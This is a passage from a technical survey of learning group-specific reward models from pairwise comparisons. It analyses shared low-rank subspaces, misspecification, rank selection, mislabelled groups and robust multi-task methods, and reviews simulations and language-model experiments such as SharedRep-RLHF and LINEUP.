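The noise direction therefore looks more than ten times as strong as the real one, and the fit uses its fifth column for noise. If the groups use the other four directions equally, the fitted spectrum is roughly 0.25 four times, followed by 0.006. The developer might take the last value as evidence of a weak but real fifth direction, even though the fitted direction is almost unrelated to the true one. Or the developer might dismiss it and refit with r = 4. The new spectrum would be almost even, with a condition number near 1, because the model would no longer include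 the direction that made the population's spectrum uneven.

Kang's own diagnostic has a different weakness. It takes the 10% of user–prompt pairs with the smallest gap between the best two responses and measures how much the users' coefficients vary along the differences between those responses, which focuses it on directions that could change a decision. But the diagnostic is a trace, which sums the contributions of all directions, so strong directions can make it large even when another direction is missing. In Kang's simulated populations, the smallest singular value of G rose from 0.12 with 10 users to 22.8 with 100, while the diagnostic rose only from 0.70 to 1.55. Kang also computed it from the true coefficients, which are available only in a simulation.

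Splitting the data gives a better test of the directions the fit found. The developer divides every group's comparisons into two halves and estimates the subspace from each half separately. A real direction that is strong enough to detect should appear in both estimates, while a noise direction should not. This test can't reveal a direction that both fits missed, so the developer can also check how well the joint model predicts each group's held-out comparisons. In the example, the model would predict the tone group's comparisons unusually poorly, but it would do much the same for a group that chooses inconsistently. Fitting the suspect group separately can distinguish the two cases if that group has supplied enough comparisons for a separate fit.

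## What happens when the shared structure is wrong

The guarantees for joint estimation assume that the shared subspace contains every group's reward weights. Zhong and colleagues call this realizability and list it, with diversity and coverage, among the conditions for their results. Real preferences are unlikely to satisfy it exactly. Suppose instead that

θₘ = Uαₘ + ξₘ,

where the remainder ξₘ is at right angles to the subspace and has squared length ε². No choice of group coefficients can reproduce ξₘ, so ε² stays in the group's squared error however many comparisons the group supplies.

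### An error that more data does not remove

In the running example with M = 2,000 and a 5% probability of failure, the earlier bounds, with their logarithms but without their constants, give a squared error of 1,003/n for separate estimation and 122/n for joint estimation. The 122 is the sum of r² = 25, r²d log(d)/M = 86 and 11 for covering all the groups at once. The table adds a remainder of ε² = 0.1 to the 122/n.

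| Comparisons per group | Separate estimation | Joint estimation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 8,800 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

When the part of a group's weights outside the shared subspace has squared length ε² = 0.1, separate estimation becomes more accurate than shared estimation above about 8,800 comparisons per group. If the part inside the subspace has length 1, the weights are then about 18 degrees out of the subspace. The crossover point is inversely proportional to ε², so it would rise to about 88,000 comparisons per group if ε² were 0.01.

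For simplicity, the calculation sets every constant to 1, although the two methods' constants may differ. It also treats the features as uncorrelated with variance 1, so the squared distance between two sets of weights equals the average squared difference between their predicted reward gaps. Finally, it ignores the fact that, with Gaussian features, leaving out ξₘ shrinks the fitted coefficients by about 2%, because the omitted part of the reward acts like extra noise in the choices.

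Finally, it assumes that the groups' remainders have equal length and point in unrelated directions. If they all lay along one direction, the developer could capture them by raising r to 6. The permanent error is what the best r directions fail to capture, and it plays the same role as the mismatch term in the bound for clusters.

### Who bears the error

A wrong shared structure can fit some groups worse than others. Suppose that 90 groups have reward weights (1, 0), another 10 have (0, 1), and the developer assumes rank 1. The developer must then fit one line through the origin and a point on that line for each group.

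Under squared loss, with equal sample sizes and uncorrelated features of equal variance, a line at angle φ to the first axis captures 90cos²φ + 10sin²φ of the groups' total squared length of 100. This is largest at φ = 0, so the best-fitting line is the first axis, with no tilt towards the ten groups at (0, 1). The closest point on that axis to (0, 1) is the origin, so the fitted model assigns zero reward to every response for each of those ten groups.

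The average squared error over the 100 groups is 0.1, the same as the permanent error in the table, but here all of it comes from the ten groups whose learned reward is zero. If the features are Gaussian with variance 1, the correct reward function predicts about 67% of a group's choices, and a reward of zero predicts half. Average accuracy over all 100 groups therefore falls only from about 67% to 66%.

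Merging would be even worse for the ten groups. It gives everyone the weights (0.9, 0.1), and because these mostly reflect other people's tastes, the ten groups' squared error is 1.62 instead of 1.

The fit weighs each group by its number of comparisons times the squared length of its weights, so the number of groups alone doesn't determine which axis it keeps. If each of the ten groups supplied more than nine times as many comparisons as each of the other 90, the fit would keep the second axis and assign those groups a reward of zero. Making the ten groups' weights more than three times as long as the others' would have the same effect.

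Applying a social objective afterwards does not fix this. Under the Egalitarian objective, the worst-off group should decide the outcome, but the ten groups have a fitted reward of zero and therefore a value of zero under every policy. The lowest value across all groups is then zero for every policy that gives the 90 groups a positive value, so the objective ranks these policies equally.

Pessimism does not help either. The confidence set around a group's fitted weights has a radius that depends on n, d, r and M, but not on how well the model fits. At n = 100,000 the squared radius in the running example is about 0.0012 and the squared remainder is 0.1, so the true weights lie about nine radii from the centre. As data accumulate, the set keeps shrinking around the wrong weights. Pessimism protects a group from random error in its estimate. For the ten groups, it would only compare rewards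 very close to zero.

### Choosing the rank

The 90-and-10 population has rank 2, so the failure comes from assuming too low a rank. In general, this leaves an average squared error equal to the combined strength of the dropped directions. If the five directions in the running example each have strength 0.2, assuming r = 4 leaves an average squared error of 0.2, however many comparisons the groups supply.

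Setting the rank too high adds less error when there are many groups. Each extra column adds d/M + 1 parameters per group, which is 1.5 with 2,000 groups. Doubling the rank to 10 raises the count from 7.5 to 15 per group, and at n = 2,000 this adds about 0.004 to the average squared error. The added error shrinks as n grows. With only 20 groups, each extra column adds 51 parameters per group, so setting the rank too high soon cancels the benefit of sharing structure.

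Setting the rank too high also weakens the theoretical guarantees. No group uses the extra directions, so the diversity condition fails and the guarantee for each individual group no longer applies as stated. The bound on the average over groups still holds because it does not require diversity.

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023), in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*, give a rule for estimating the rank:

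1. Fit each group's weights separately.
2. Shorten any unusually long weight vectors, to limit the influence of groups unlike the rest.
3. Stack the vectors in a matrix, divide by √M, and count the singular values above a threshold proportional to √((d + log M)/n), plus an allowance for unusual groups.

The count is provably correct with high probability if the groups' subspaces are nearly the same, the groups are diverse, and n is well above r(d + log M). In simulations where the subspaces were nearly the same, the count was close to the true rank even though n was smaller than r(d + log M).

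The threshold is high, however, because separate fits are noisy. The paper's experiments set the threshold's constant to 0.5. With that value, d = 1,000 and no allowance for unusual groups, the rule drops directions with strength below about 0.126 at n = 2,000. It would drop the second axis of the 90-and-10 population, which has strength 0.1, and return rank 1. At n = 3,000 the cut-off is 0.084, so the rule would keep both axes. A developer worried about small groups could choose a higher rank than the rule returns.

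### Missing features and wrong labels

Two other faults damage separate estimation as much as joint estimation. One is a feature vector that leaves out something a group cares about. Suppose a group values correct medical advice, but the features cover only length, tone and topic. Two responses can then have identical features even though the group strongly prefers one of them, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

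Both methods then converge to weights that use the recorded features as stand-ins for correctness, as far as they correlate with it. If the missing feature is uncorrelated with the others and contributes 0.1 to the variance of the reward gap, separate estimation also has a permanent error of 0.1 and loses the advantage it had in the table. Raising the rank cannot help, because the subspace contains only combinations of recorded features. The developer has to change the features, for instance by training more of the network. The developer can detect the fault by collecting repeated comparisons of pairs with nearly identical features. A linear reward predicts an even split on such pairs, so a consistent preference shows that something is missing.

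The other fault is a wrong group label. Zhong and colleagues take the set of groups as given and assume that each comparison's recorded identity is correct. Suppose that a fraction q of the comparisons filed under group m really come from group k. Under squared loss, with the same distribution of pairs in both groups, the fitted weights approach

(1 − q)θₘ + qθₖ.

This mixture still lies in the shared subspace, so joint estimation can find the correct subspace but still give group m the wrong coefficients. With q = 0.2 and two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, the squared error is 0.2² × 2 = 0.08. If the misfiled comparisons come at random from the whole population, every group's weights move towards the population average. The strength of the directions on which groups disagree is then multiplied by (1 − q)², which makes those directions harder to find.

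A label that is too broad, such as "over 60", has a similar effect, because it merges annotators who may disagree. Labels that are too narrow do much less harm under joint estimation, because splitting a group in two adds only r coefficients, although each half then has fewer comparisons for estimating its own. When the dataset records individual annotators, the developer can treat each annotator as a group and check whether people under one label have similar coefficients.

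### Letting a group leave the subspace

If the features and labels are sound, the developer can limit the damage by treating the subspace as a default that a group's own data can override. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, do this by choosing U, the coefficients and every group's full weights together to minimise

Σₘ [ Lₘ(θₘ) + λ‖θₘ − Uαₘ‖ ],

where Lₘ(θₘ) measures how badly the weights predict group m's choices and λ sets the strength of the pull towards the subspace.

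The method depends on penalising the distance itself rather than its square. Duan and Wang explain this with a simpler problem, in which each group has a single number to estimate and the penalty pulls the estimates towards a common centre. Suppose the centre is 2 and λ is 1. A group whose data average 2.6 gets an estimate of exactly 2, a group whose data average 5 gets 4, and no estimate moves by more than 1. A squared penalty that moved every estimate halfway to the centre would give 2.3 and 3.5, and its pull would grow without limit for more distant groups. Such shrinkage can lower the average error over all groups while making the estimates for unusual groups much worse.

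In the full method, a group that fits the subspace well gets weights exactly inside it. A group that fits badly gets weights outside the subspace but near its separate estimate. Duan and Wang prove that the distance between a group's weights and its separate estimate is at most 2λ divided by the smallest curvature of the expected loss near the true weights, even if the assumed structure is entirely wrong. If λ is of order √((d + log M)/n), this distance is comparable to the error of separate estimation, so the method's error is at most a constant factor larger.

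The result covers logistic regression, and therefore Bradley–Terry comparisons. However, its protection is weaker when reward gaps are large, because σ flattens and the curvature becomes small. The same flattening increased the single-group constant.

To show that the method also keeps the benefit of a shared subspace, Duan and Wang need a pull about r times stronger. For comparisons and no outlying groups, the squared error of every group is then at most a constant times

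r²d/(Mn) + r² log(M)/n + min(r²ε², λ²),

where ε² is now the largest squared remainder. When the remainders are small enough, the method gives the same answer as ordinary joint estimation, so the protection costs nothing in accuracy. When they are large, λ² caps the loss. But with the stronger pull, λ² is about r²d/n, or 25 times the rate of separate estimation in the running example. Duan and Wang treat r as a constant when they describe the method as never worse than separate estimation, and for a fixed r they prove a matching lower bound.

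The theorem also requires n to exceed a constant times rd log(n) log(M). If the constant is 1, that is about 500,000 comparisons per group in the running example. With that many comparisons, separate estimation already has a squared error of 0.002. The weaker guarantee, that no group's estimate is far from its separate estimate, holds from about 86,000 comparisons per group.

The method seems to work with much less data than this. In simulations with 30 groups, 50 features, 200 numerical scores per group and a true rank of 3, ordinary joint estimation quickly got worse as the remainders grew. The adaptive version matched joint estimation when the remainders were small and never did worse than separate estimation.

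Duan and Wang also tested the method on smartphone sensor readings from 30 volunteers, treating each volunteer as a group and distinguishing sitting from other activities. The share of test readings misclassified was 3.5% with merging, 2.0% with separate estimation, 1.3% with ordinary joint estimation and 0.8% with the adaptive version. Some sharing helped even though the volunteers differed too much for merging to work well.

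### Similar subspaces and outlying groups

Tian and colleagues instead model misspecification by giving each ordinary group its own r-dimensional subspace, where the sine of the largest angle between that subspace and a central one is at most h. A group whose weights have length 1 then has a remainder of squared length at most h². A further fraction ω of the groups can differ arbitrarily, and the developer does not know which ones.

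They analyse two methods. The penalised method fits all the groups' subspaces together, with a penalty on their distance from a central subspace. The spectral method fits each group separately, shortens unusually long weight vectors, stacks the vectors and takes the r leading directions as the central subspace. Both methods then refit each group's full weights on its own data, with an unsquared penalty on the distance from the joint estimate. As in Duan and Wang's method, this lets a group's estimate move away from a bad subspace.

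The table compares the proved squared errors for the running example of 2,000 groups whose weights have length about 1. It covers the case with no outlying groups and omits constants and logarithms. The first row combines the guarantee for an exact subspace with the permanent error calculated above.

| Method | Squared error for every group | Capped at | Minimum n for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
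| Joint estimation | 37.5/n + ε² | no cap | above d |
| Duan and Wang | 37.5/n + 25ε² | 25,000/n | above rd log(n) log(M) |
| Tian and colleagues, penalised | 37.5/n + 5h² | 1,000/n | above r(d + log M) |
| Tian and colleagues, spectral | 7.5/n + h² | 1,000/n | above d + log M |
| Lower bound for any method | 7.5/n + h² | 1,000/n | (numerical scores) |

The spectral method matches the lower bound, except that the h² in its row can be up to r times larger if the misfit is concentrated in a few directions. The lower bound applies to every method, so changing the algorithm cannot remove the permanent error. With h² = 0.1, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than 0.1 until each group has around 10,000 comparisons, when separate estimation becomes more accurate. Tian and colleagues add a method that achieves the better of the two rates without knowing h.

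The spectral result also bears on the √r gap in the guarantee of Zhong and colleagues. When h is zero, the squared error for every group, not only the average over groups, has the order that parameter counting suggests, up to logarithmic factors. The result extends to logistic regression if reward gaps are bounded, but in the running example each group must supply well over 1,000 comparisons.

The fallback protects a group only if the group has enough comparisons to make its separate estimate useful. Below about d comparisons, the cap of d/n exceeds 1, the error from giving the group a reward of zero. Small groups, which have the most to gain from sharing, therefore have no protection if the shared structure is wrong. For numerical scores, Tian and colleagues note that the penalised method needs only about r + log M examples per group if the developer gives up the fallback. In the running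 example that is about 13 instead of more than 1,000, but a wrong subspace can then make a group worse off than separate estimation would.

When a fraction ω of groups are outlying, they add about ω²r³d/n to the squared error of ordinary groups under the penalised method. With r = 5, this added error is 5% of the separate rate when 2% of groups are outlying, and it exceeds the separate rate when about 9% are. Under the spectral method, outlying groups add ωr, which is 0.1 when r = 5 and 2% of groups are outlying, and which does not shrink as n grows.

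If a linear reward describes the outlying groups, their error falls at the same rate as if each were estimated separately. In the 90-and-10 population with 1,000 features, the ten outlying groups would go from a squared error of 1 to about 0.5 at n = 2,000, and to 0.1 at n = 10,000. They would gain nothing from one another's comparisons, even though they have identical tastes. Raising the rank to 2 would let them pool those comparisons.

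In simulations with 100 groups, 50 features, 100 scores per group and r = 5, once 2% of the groups were outliers, every other method did no better on the ordinary groups than estimating each group separately. This included Duan and Wang's method, which had coped well with 20% outliers in its own simulations. The outliers were much more extreme in the later test, with weight vectors nearly five times as long as those of ordinary groups, compared with roughly equal lengths in the earlier one. Each group also had only twice as many scores as features, compared with four times as many in the earlier test. Duan and Wang's theorem for shared subspaces does not cover outlying groups, so the later result does not contradict it.

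Tian and colleagues also found that assuming a shared subspace leads to larger errors for groups with stronger preferences. In their simulations, the error of joint estimation rose almost in proportion to the length of a group's weight vector, because a tilt in the subspace misplaces long vectors further than short ones. The error of separate estimation did not depend on the vector's length.

Their test on the smartphone readings used all 561 features and at most 205 training examples per volunteer. Separate estimation had an error rate of 1.66%. Ordinary joint estimation had 1.62% at rank 5 and 1.36% at rank 15, so here too, setting the rank too low did more harm than setting it too high. The penalised method did best or tied for best at every rank. The spectral method had 1.85% at rank 5, worse than separate estimation. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it holds only up to a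 constant factor and requires more examples than features.

Neither paper covers choosing a policy. Both bound the error in the weights, assuming the data vary in every direction, so a developer would still need a coverage condition to turn their results into bounds on a policy's suboptimality. The shared LoRA bound of Liu, Wang and colleagues does cover policies learned from comparisons and explicitly includes the misfit, but the bound has no cap and their method has no fallback.

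Pessimism needs a confidence set as well as an estimate. An adaptive method may bring a group's estimate much closer to the truth, but the developer cannot safely shrink the confidence set to match. Duan and Wang show for their simpler problem that the developer cannot tell from the data how much a group has gained from sharing. Doing so would require estimating how far apart the groups are, and the error in that estimate is as large as the error that sharing might have removed. A confidence set that remains valid when the subspace is wrong therefore needs roughly the radius of separate estimation, and a pessimistic policy that uses this set loses most of the guaranteed benefit of sharing.

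### Can the data show which groups to pool?

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) proves a limit on how well a developer can avoid misspecification by testing which groups are similar and sharing only among those. It considers N source groups with n labelled examples each, and a target group with n₀ examples of its own. The task is to classify new examples from the target group.

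The setting looks favourable to pooling, because the same classifier is best for every group. The groups differ only in how informative their data are. A source is informative if any classifier that does nearly as well as possible on the source also does nearly as well as possible on the target. An uninformative source has few examples near the boundary between the two classes, so a classifier can put the boundary in the wrong place and still do well on the source.

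The theorem compares two learners that have the same examples when N is very large. The first is also given the order of the sources from most to least informative, and it can make its error on the target as small as desired by using enough sources. The second is not given the order, and in the worst case its error is no better than the target's own n₀ examples allow, up to a constant. The sources contain enough information to solve the problem, but the second learner cannot tell which ones are informative. In the proof, uninformative sources vastly outnumber informative ones, their data look just as good, and noise in their labels points to the wrong classifier.

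The result applies only when each source is small and its labels are noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure noise with a number β between 0 and 1, where 1 means every label is reliably better than a coin toss. They require β < 1 and n < 2/β − 1, where n is the number of comparisons per source. For Bradley–Terry comparisons in which near-ties are about as common as other small reward gaps, their definitions give β = 1/2, so the theorem covers sources with one or two comparisons each. If near-ties were more common, β would be lower and the theorem would cover larger sources. At β = 1, merging all the data is close to the best possible, but only because all the groups share one best classifier.

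The theorem does not rule out the methods of Duan and Wang or of Tian and colleagues. Both methods assume large samples from each group and a hidden structure shared across groups, a case Hanneke and Kpotufe say they do not treat. Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that a learner without the order can do much better when only a fixed fraction of the sources is far from the target.

For reward learning, the theorem implies that relying on an automatic search for similar groups is risky when thousands of annotators have each judged a pair or two. The developer then needs information from outside the comparisons, such as a shared language or profession, or a reason to believe that most groups are similar. This information can be rough, because a learner given the order of the sources does nearly as well when that order is slightly wrong, as long as the mistakes don't put uninformative sources ahead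 of the ones it needs.

### How much lies outside the shared space

Whether sharing helps depends on the size of the remainder, which cannot be derived from theory. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, measured something close to it for language models adapted to individual users. They used tasks from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, and their data were records of what each user had previously written or chosen, not comparisons.

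One study trained a separate LoRA correction, or adapter, for each user. It then identified output directions common to some users' adapters and measured how much of other users' adapters these directions captured. On four tasks, 32 of the 4,096 possible directions captured between 54% and 68% of the squared size of the held-out adapters, compared with under 1% for random directions. The remaining 32% to 46% lay outside the shared space.

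Some of that overlap has nothing to do with users. When Sui and colleagues shuffled the training examples among made-up users and repeated the procedure, the resulting directions still captured 38% to 54% of the real users' adapters. Grouping the examples by real user added 14 to 21 percentage points.

The part outside the shared space may also matter less than its size suggests. In another test, they estimated from a user's history how the model's internal state should change, then checked whether this change would also improve answers to the user's new queries. On the two tasks, an eight-dimensional shared space captured 13% and 17% of the changes needed for the new queries, but kept 35% and 29% of the benefit that carried over from the history. Measuring the part outside the shared space by its weights can therefore overstate the loss in performance, although about two thirds of the benefit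 was still missing.

Their system, LINEUP, learns its shared components from earlier users and then fits just eight numbers for each new user. The private adapters they compared it with have 4.19 million. Their theory bounds how far the fitted user's expected loss exceeds the lowest loss that any correction of the same kind could reach, inside the shared space or not. The bound is

A + I − Δ + g²/(2λ).

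A is the approximation error of the shared space, which is the extra loss that remains even with the best eight numbers. I is the extra loss at the starting point, which the system predicts from the user's history. Δ is the improvement that fitting achieves on the user's own examples. The last term accounts for the possibility that those examples don't represent future queries. In it, g is the largest difference between the change to the eight numbers indicated by the examples and the change indicated by future queries, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting point.

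In a simplified case with a quadratic loss, the error from noise in the user's examples is at most proportional to r/n, with r = 8 here, while A does not depend on n. The calculation at the start of the section has the same form, with ε² in place of A.

Even so, LINEUP did better than the private adapters and seven other baselines on all 12 measures across six tasks. The average user history ranged from tens of records to nearly a thousand, far fewer than the number of parameters in a private adapter. With so few records, the permanent error from sharing a structure appears to be smaller than the error from estimating everything separately. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because LINEUP also selects and combines shared components for each query. The results are also averages over users, and users whose tastes lie mostly outside the shared space have no way to leave it.

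## Experiments with constructed groups

Measuring the error in a group's estimated reward weights requires knowing the true weights, which nobody knows for real annotators. Researchers therefore construct groups by choosing each group's reward function and generating its comparisons from that function. They can then calculate exactly how far an estimate is from the truth and how much reward a learned policy loses. But they also choose whether the weights lie in a shared subspace, how evenly the groups spread over it, and how far apart the responses' rewards are. These experiments can show how loose the bounds are and whether a method exploits a shared structure that exists, but not that people's preferences have such a structure.

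### Twenty-four groups in a three-dimensional subspace

Zhong and colleagues tested joint estimation on 24 groups, with d = 24 features and rank r = 3. The groups form three clusters of eight. The reward in each cluster depends on one of the three shared directions, and groups within a cluster differ only in the strength of that dependence, by at most 5% either way. The three directions are therefore almost equally strong, so the diversity condition holds about as well as it can. The other 21 features differ between responses but do not affect any group's reward, and the fit has to estimate this from the comparisons.

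The simulation uses three prompts, each with nine possible responses. One response is a reference, and every group compares it equally often with each of the other eight. Half the groups supply n comparisons each and half supply 2n, where n ranges from 150 to 3,000. Zhong and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times for each value of n.

Joint estimation produced policies with lower Nash suboptimality than separate estimation or merging at every sample size. Separate estimation improved with more data, while the gap for merging remained large. Weighting groups equally in the merged fit, instead of weighting comparisons equally, did not remove this gap.

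Only the joint method uses pessimism, so this comparison of policies combines the effects of sharing and pessimism. The errors in the weights, reported in the appendix, isolate the effect of sharing. They are root-mean-square errors over the 24 groups, in a covariance-weighted norm.

| Comparisons per group (n) | Joint estimation | Separate estimation | Ratio of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
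| 150 | 0.399 | 0.622 | 2.4 |
| 3,000 | 0.119 | 0.225 | 3.6 |

Parameter counting predicts a ratio of about 4.3, since separate estimation fits 24 numbers per group and joint estimation about 5.6. The result at n = 3,000 is not far below that. At n = 150, half the groups judge each pair only about six times, and the other half about twelve times. Without a limit on the length of the weights, a response that wins every time would get an infinite reward. The joint fit uses a limit of 1.06, just above the largest possible true length of 1.05. If the separate fits use the same limit, it may provide some of the benefit that would otherwise come from sharing.

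The theorem for joint estimation does not predict a gain at these sizes. Because M equals d, the term for learning the subspace is r² log d = 28.6, which exceeds the 24 weights of a separate fit. With the other terms and a 5% probability of failure, the totals are about 44 for joint estimation and 27 for separate estimation, before constants. The bound is therefore loose compared with the results in the table, partly because the theorem covers the worst-estimated group and the table gives averages. The intermediate bound on the average error has r + r log d = 12.5 and predicts a gain of only about a factor of two.

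Zhong and colleagues also checked how often the confidence sets contained the true weights of all 24 groups at once. The theorem leaves a constant in the radius unspecified, so they tried several values. The paper gives its main choice as 2.6 in one place and 2.4 in another. With 2.4, the sets contained all 24 weight vectors in 99% of runs on average, and in at least 98% at every sample size, against a target of 95%. That constant gives a radius of about 0.27 at n = 3,000, larger than the typical error of separate estimation. A developer with real annotators could not tune the constant this way, because the check requires knowing the true weights.

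The chosen rewards also explain why merging fails. On each prompt, each cluster has a specialist response that it strongly favours, and there is a compromise that all three clusters like moderately. The best policy under the Nash objective gives each cluster its specialist response on one of the three prompts. With enough data, the merged fit picks the compromise every time, because the compromise beats the reference in 84% of comparisons, while each specialist response beats it in only 74%. The merged policy's Nash welfare is 9.17, compared with 9.22 for the best policy. The gap looks small partly because Zhong and colleagues add 8.5 to every reward to keep all the values positive.

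They also scored the policy they had chosen for the Nash objective under the other two objectives, and it lost less than the merged policy under both. But about half of its loss would remain even with unlimited data, because each objective has a different best policy.

A clustering method might have done even better. Groups in the same cluster are nearly identical, so sorting the groups into three clusters would leave only 72 weights to estimate, or three per group. The simulation shows that joint estimation beats separate estimation and merging when the assumptions of joint estimation hold. It does not show that a shared subspace is the best model for groups that fall into clusters.

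A second simulation by Zhong and colleagues drops the reward model and works directly with how often each response beats each of the others. Two groups compare three responses, and one group supplies twice as many comparisons as the other. Merging the raw counts favours the larger group's choice, however much data there is. Averaging the two groups' win rates with equal weight gives the right answer, and this result does not depend on a shared subspace.

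### Simulated users with clear favourites

In Kang's simulations, five numbers describe each prompt and five describe each response. Multiplying each prompt number by each response number gives 25 products, and a reward is a weighted sum of these products, so d = 25. The rank is 10.

The online simulation has ten users. Any ten weight vectors lie in some ten-dimensional subspace, so assuming rank 10 does not restrict them. The joint model is therefore as flexible as ten separate models, and the simulation cannot show that sharing reduces the number of comparisons each user must supply.

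The experiment tests whether a system that keeps refitting and favouring high-scoring responses eventually stops making mistakes. Kang ran the system once at each of three settings, for 400,000 rounds each time. The settings differ in how strongly the system favours those responses, and all three runs use the same ten users. Kang describes the result as a qualitative check.

The simulated population was built to satisfy both of the theory's main conditions. The users' coefficients span all ten directions, and the best response to every prompt has a reward at least 1 higher than the second-best, so it would win at least 73% of comparisons between the two. The sampling is also more favourable than in the theorem, where the learned policy generates both responses. In the simulation, the policy generates one response and the other is chosen uniformly at random, which ensures that comparisons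 keep including responses the policy would rarely generate.

| Setting | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | After 400,000 rounds | Last round with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Regret clearly flattens, as the theorem predicts, but the published graph stops at round 200,000, and two of the three runs had mistakes after that. The runs are also too short to distinguish a fixed limit from slow logarithmic growth, because log T rises by only 6% between 200,000 and 400,000 rounds. Kang did not simulate a less diverse population for comparison, so the runs provide little evidence about how much diversity matters.

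The offline simulations used 10, 50 and 100 users and up to 100,000 comparisons in total. Average regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of comparisons for all three group sizes. This is expected when the gap between the best two responses is fixed, and Kang again enforced a minimum gap, this time of 0.2. Sharing could have helped, because the number of parameters per user falls from 25 with 10 users to 13 with 50 and 11.5 with 100. But Kang did not fit separate or merged rewards to the same data, so we cannot tell how much sharing contributed.

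### Language models and a small minority

Mukherjee and colleagues tested SharedRep-RLHF by training small language models for two constructed groups, a majority and a minority that supplied between 1% and 20% of the comparisons. Their baseline was MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues that fits a separate reward model to each group. Both methods then train one policy to maximise the fitted reward of the group that seems worst off.

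In the first test, GPT-2 continues film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The majority wants short text, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. The second test uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. The other 80% is brevity for the majority and detailed, Socratic explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average scores, including the score of a policy trained on the true rewards.

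| Minority's share of the data | IMDb, separate | IMDb, SharedRep | GSM8K, separate | GSM8K, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Policy trained on true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

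SharedRep-RLHF did better at every share on IMDb. On GSM8K it did better up to 10% and worse at 15% and 20%.

A low-rank assumption cannot explain the gains. The paper's K, the number of shared columns, corresponds to r and is 2 on IMDb and 16 on GSM8K. Two weight vectors always lie in a two-dimensional subspace, so neither value restricts two groups. Requiring each group's coefficients to be non-negative and sum to 1 adds no restriction, because the columns can be the two groups' own weights. With fixed features and enough data, the joint and separate fits would therefore give the same answer. Mukherjee and colleagues also varied K on IMDb, and K = 32 gave the minority its highest average score at both 1% and 20%. If a tight rank limit caused the gain, a large K should have done worse.

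The training process may explain part of the difference. IMDb has 25,000 training reviews, so a 1% minority supplies about 250 comparisons if each review yields one pair. GPT-2 has 768 features, so many sets of weights fit those comparisons equally well. Which set training reaches depends on the starting point and the architecture. In SharedRep-RLHF, both groups' rewards pass through a common layer shaped mostly by the majority's comparisons. Training can therefore pull the minority's reward towards the majority's tastes even though the model doesn't require the two to be similar.

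The scores on IMDb fit this explanation. The majority's score measures brevity alone, and at a 1% share it rose from 0.445 with separate models to 0.693 with SharedRep-RLHF. If the minority's score uses the same measure of brevity, shorter text accounts for 0.3 × 0.248 = 0.074 of the minority's gain of 0.097, and only about a quarter of the gain came from more positive text, the preference that distinguishes the minority. By the same calculation, SharedRep-RLHF's reviews at a 20% share were shorter but slightly less positive than those of the separate models. The system apparently learned what the groups have in common from the majority's data. This agrees with the lower bound, which implies that a group's own coefficients must be learned from its own comparisons.

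A merged reward model would have been a useful baseline. At a 1% share, it would have learned almost nothing except brevity. If its policy had matched the 0.848 brevity score of the policy trained on true rewards, an average sentiment score of only 0.62 would have been enough to equal SharedRep-RLHF's score with the minority, and even the separate models' reviews averaged about 0.65 on sentiment.

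Another possible cause is that comparisons do not determine the level of each group's rewards. Adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group seems worst off. Two separate models and one model with a common layer may have different constants, so the policies trained on them may be optimized for different groups. This could explain the odd result on GSM8K at a 5% share, where the policy based on separate models scored 0.687 with the majority and 0.137 with the minority.

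On GSM8K, the minority's score under SharedRep-RLHF fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as its share rose from 1% to 20%. With separate models, the score was lower at 5% than at 1%. Sampling error alone would not produce this pattern. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs.

The win rates are mixed too. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how often each policy's response outscored the response from the policy trained on true rewards. On IMDb at a 1% share, the minority's win rate rose from 21% with separate models to 25% with SharedRep-RLHF, but the majority's fell from 27% to 21% even though its average score rose sharply.

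In a third, preliminary test, a 1.1-billion-parameter model answers prompts from a dialogue dataset. The minority values only helpfulness, and the majority gives harmlessness a weight of 70%. With a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. The majority scored lower than the minority under both methods, so by these scores SharedRep-RLHF did worse for the worst-off group, which it was supposed to protect.

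### Recombining learned experts

A system can also learn shared components without knowing who made each comparison. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied reward models that combine several linear reward functions, called experts, on top of fixed features. A small network called the router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained 20 experts and a router on merged comparisons, then froze the experts and adjusted only the router for each new user. The experts resemble the columns of a shared subspace and the router's weights resemble a user's coefficients, except that the weights change from prompt to prompt.

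The experiments compared ordinary training with a sparse version that adds three penalties. The first two discourage the router from spreading weight over many experts on one prompt and from leaving experts unused. The third discourages experts from predicting similar reward gaps.

One test used five simulated users from PersonalLLM, each defined by a random mixture of ten existing reward models. The router adapted to 50 comparisons per user, and the researchers measured accuracy on 200 more. The table includes MiCRo, an earlier mixture method that encourages its router to spread weight evenly.

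| Reward model | Accuracy before adaptation | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward function | 92.4% | not adapted |
| Ordinary mixture | 93.5% | 92.7% |
| MiCRo | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| Sparse mixture | 91.6% | 94.1% |

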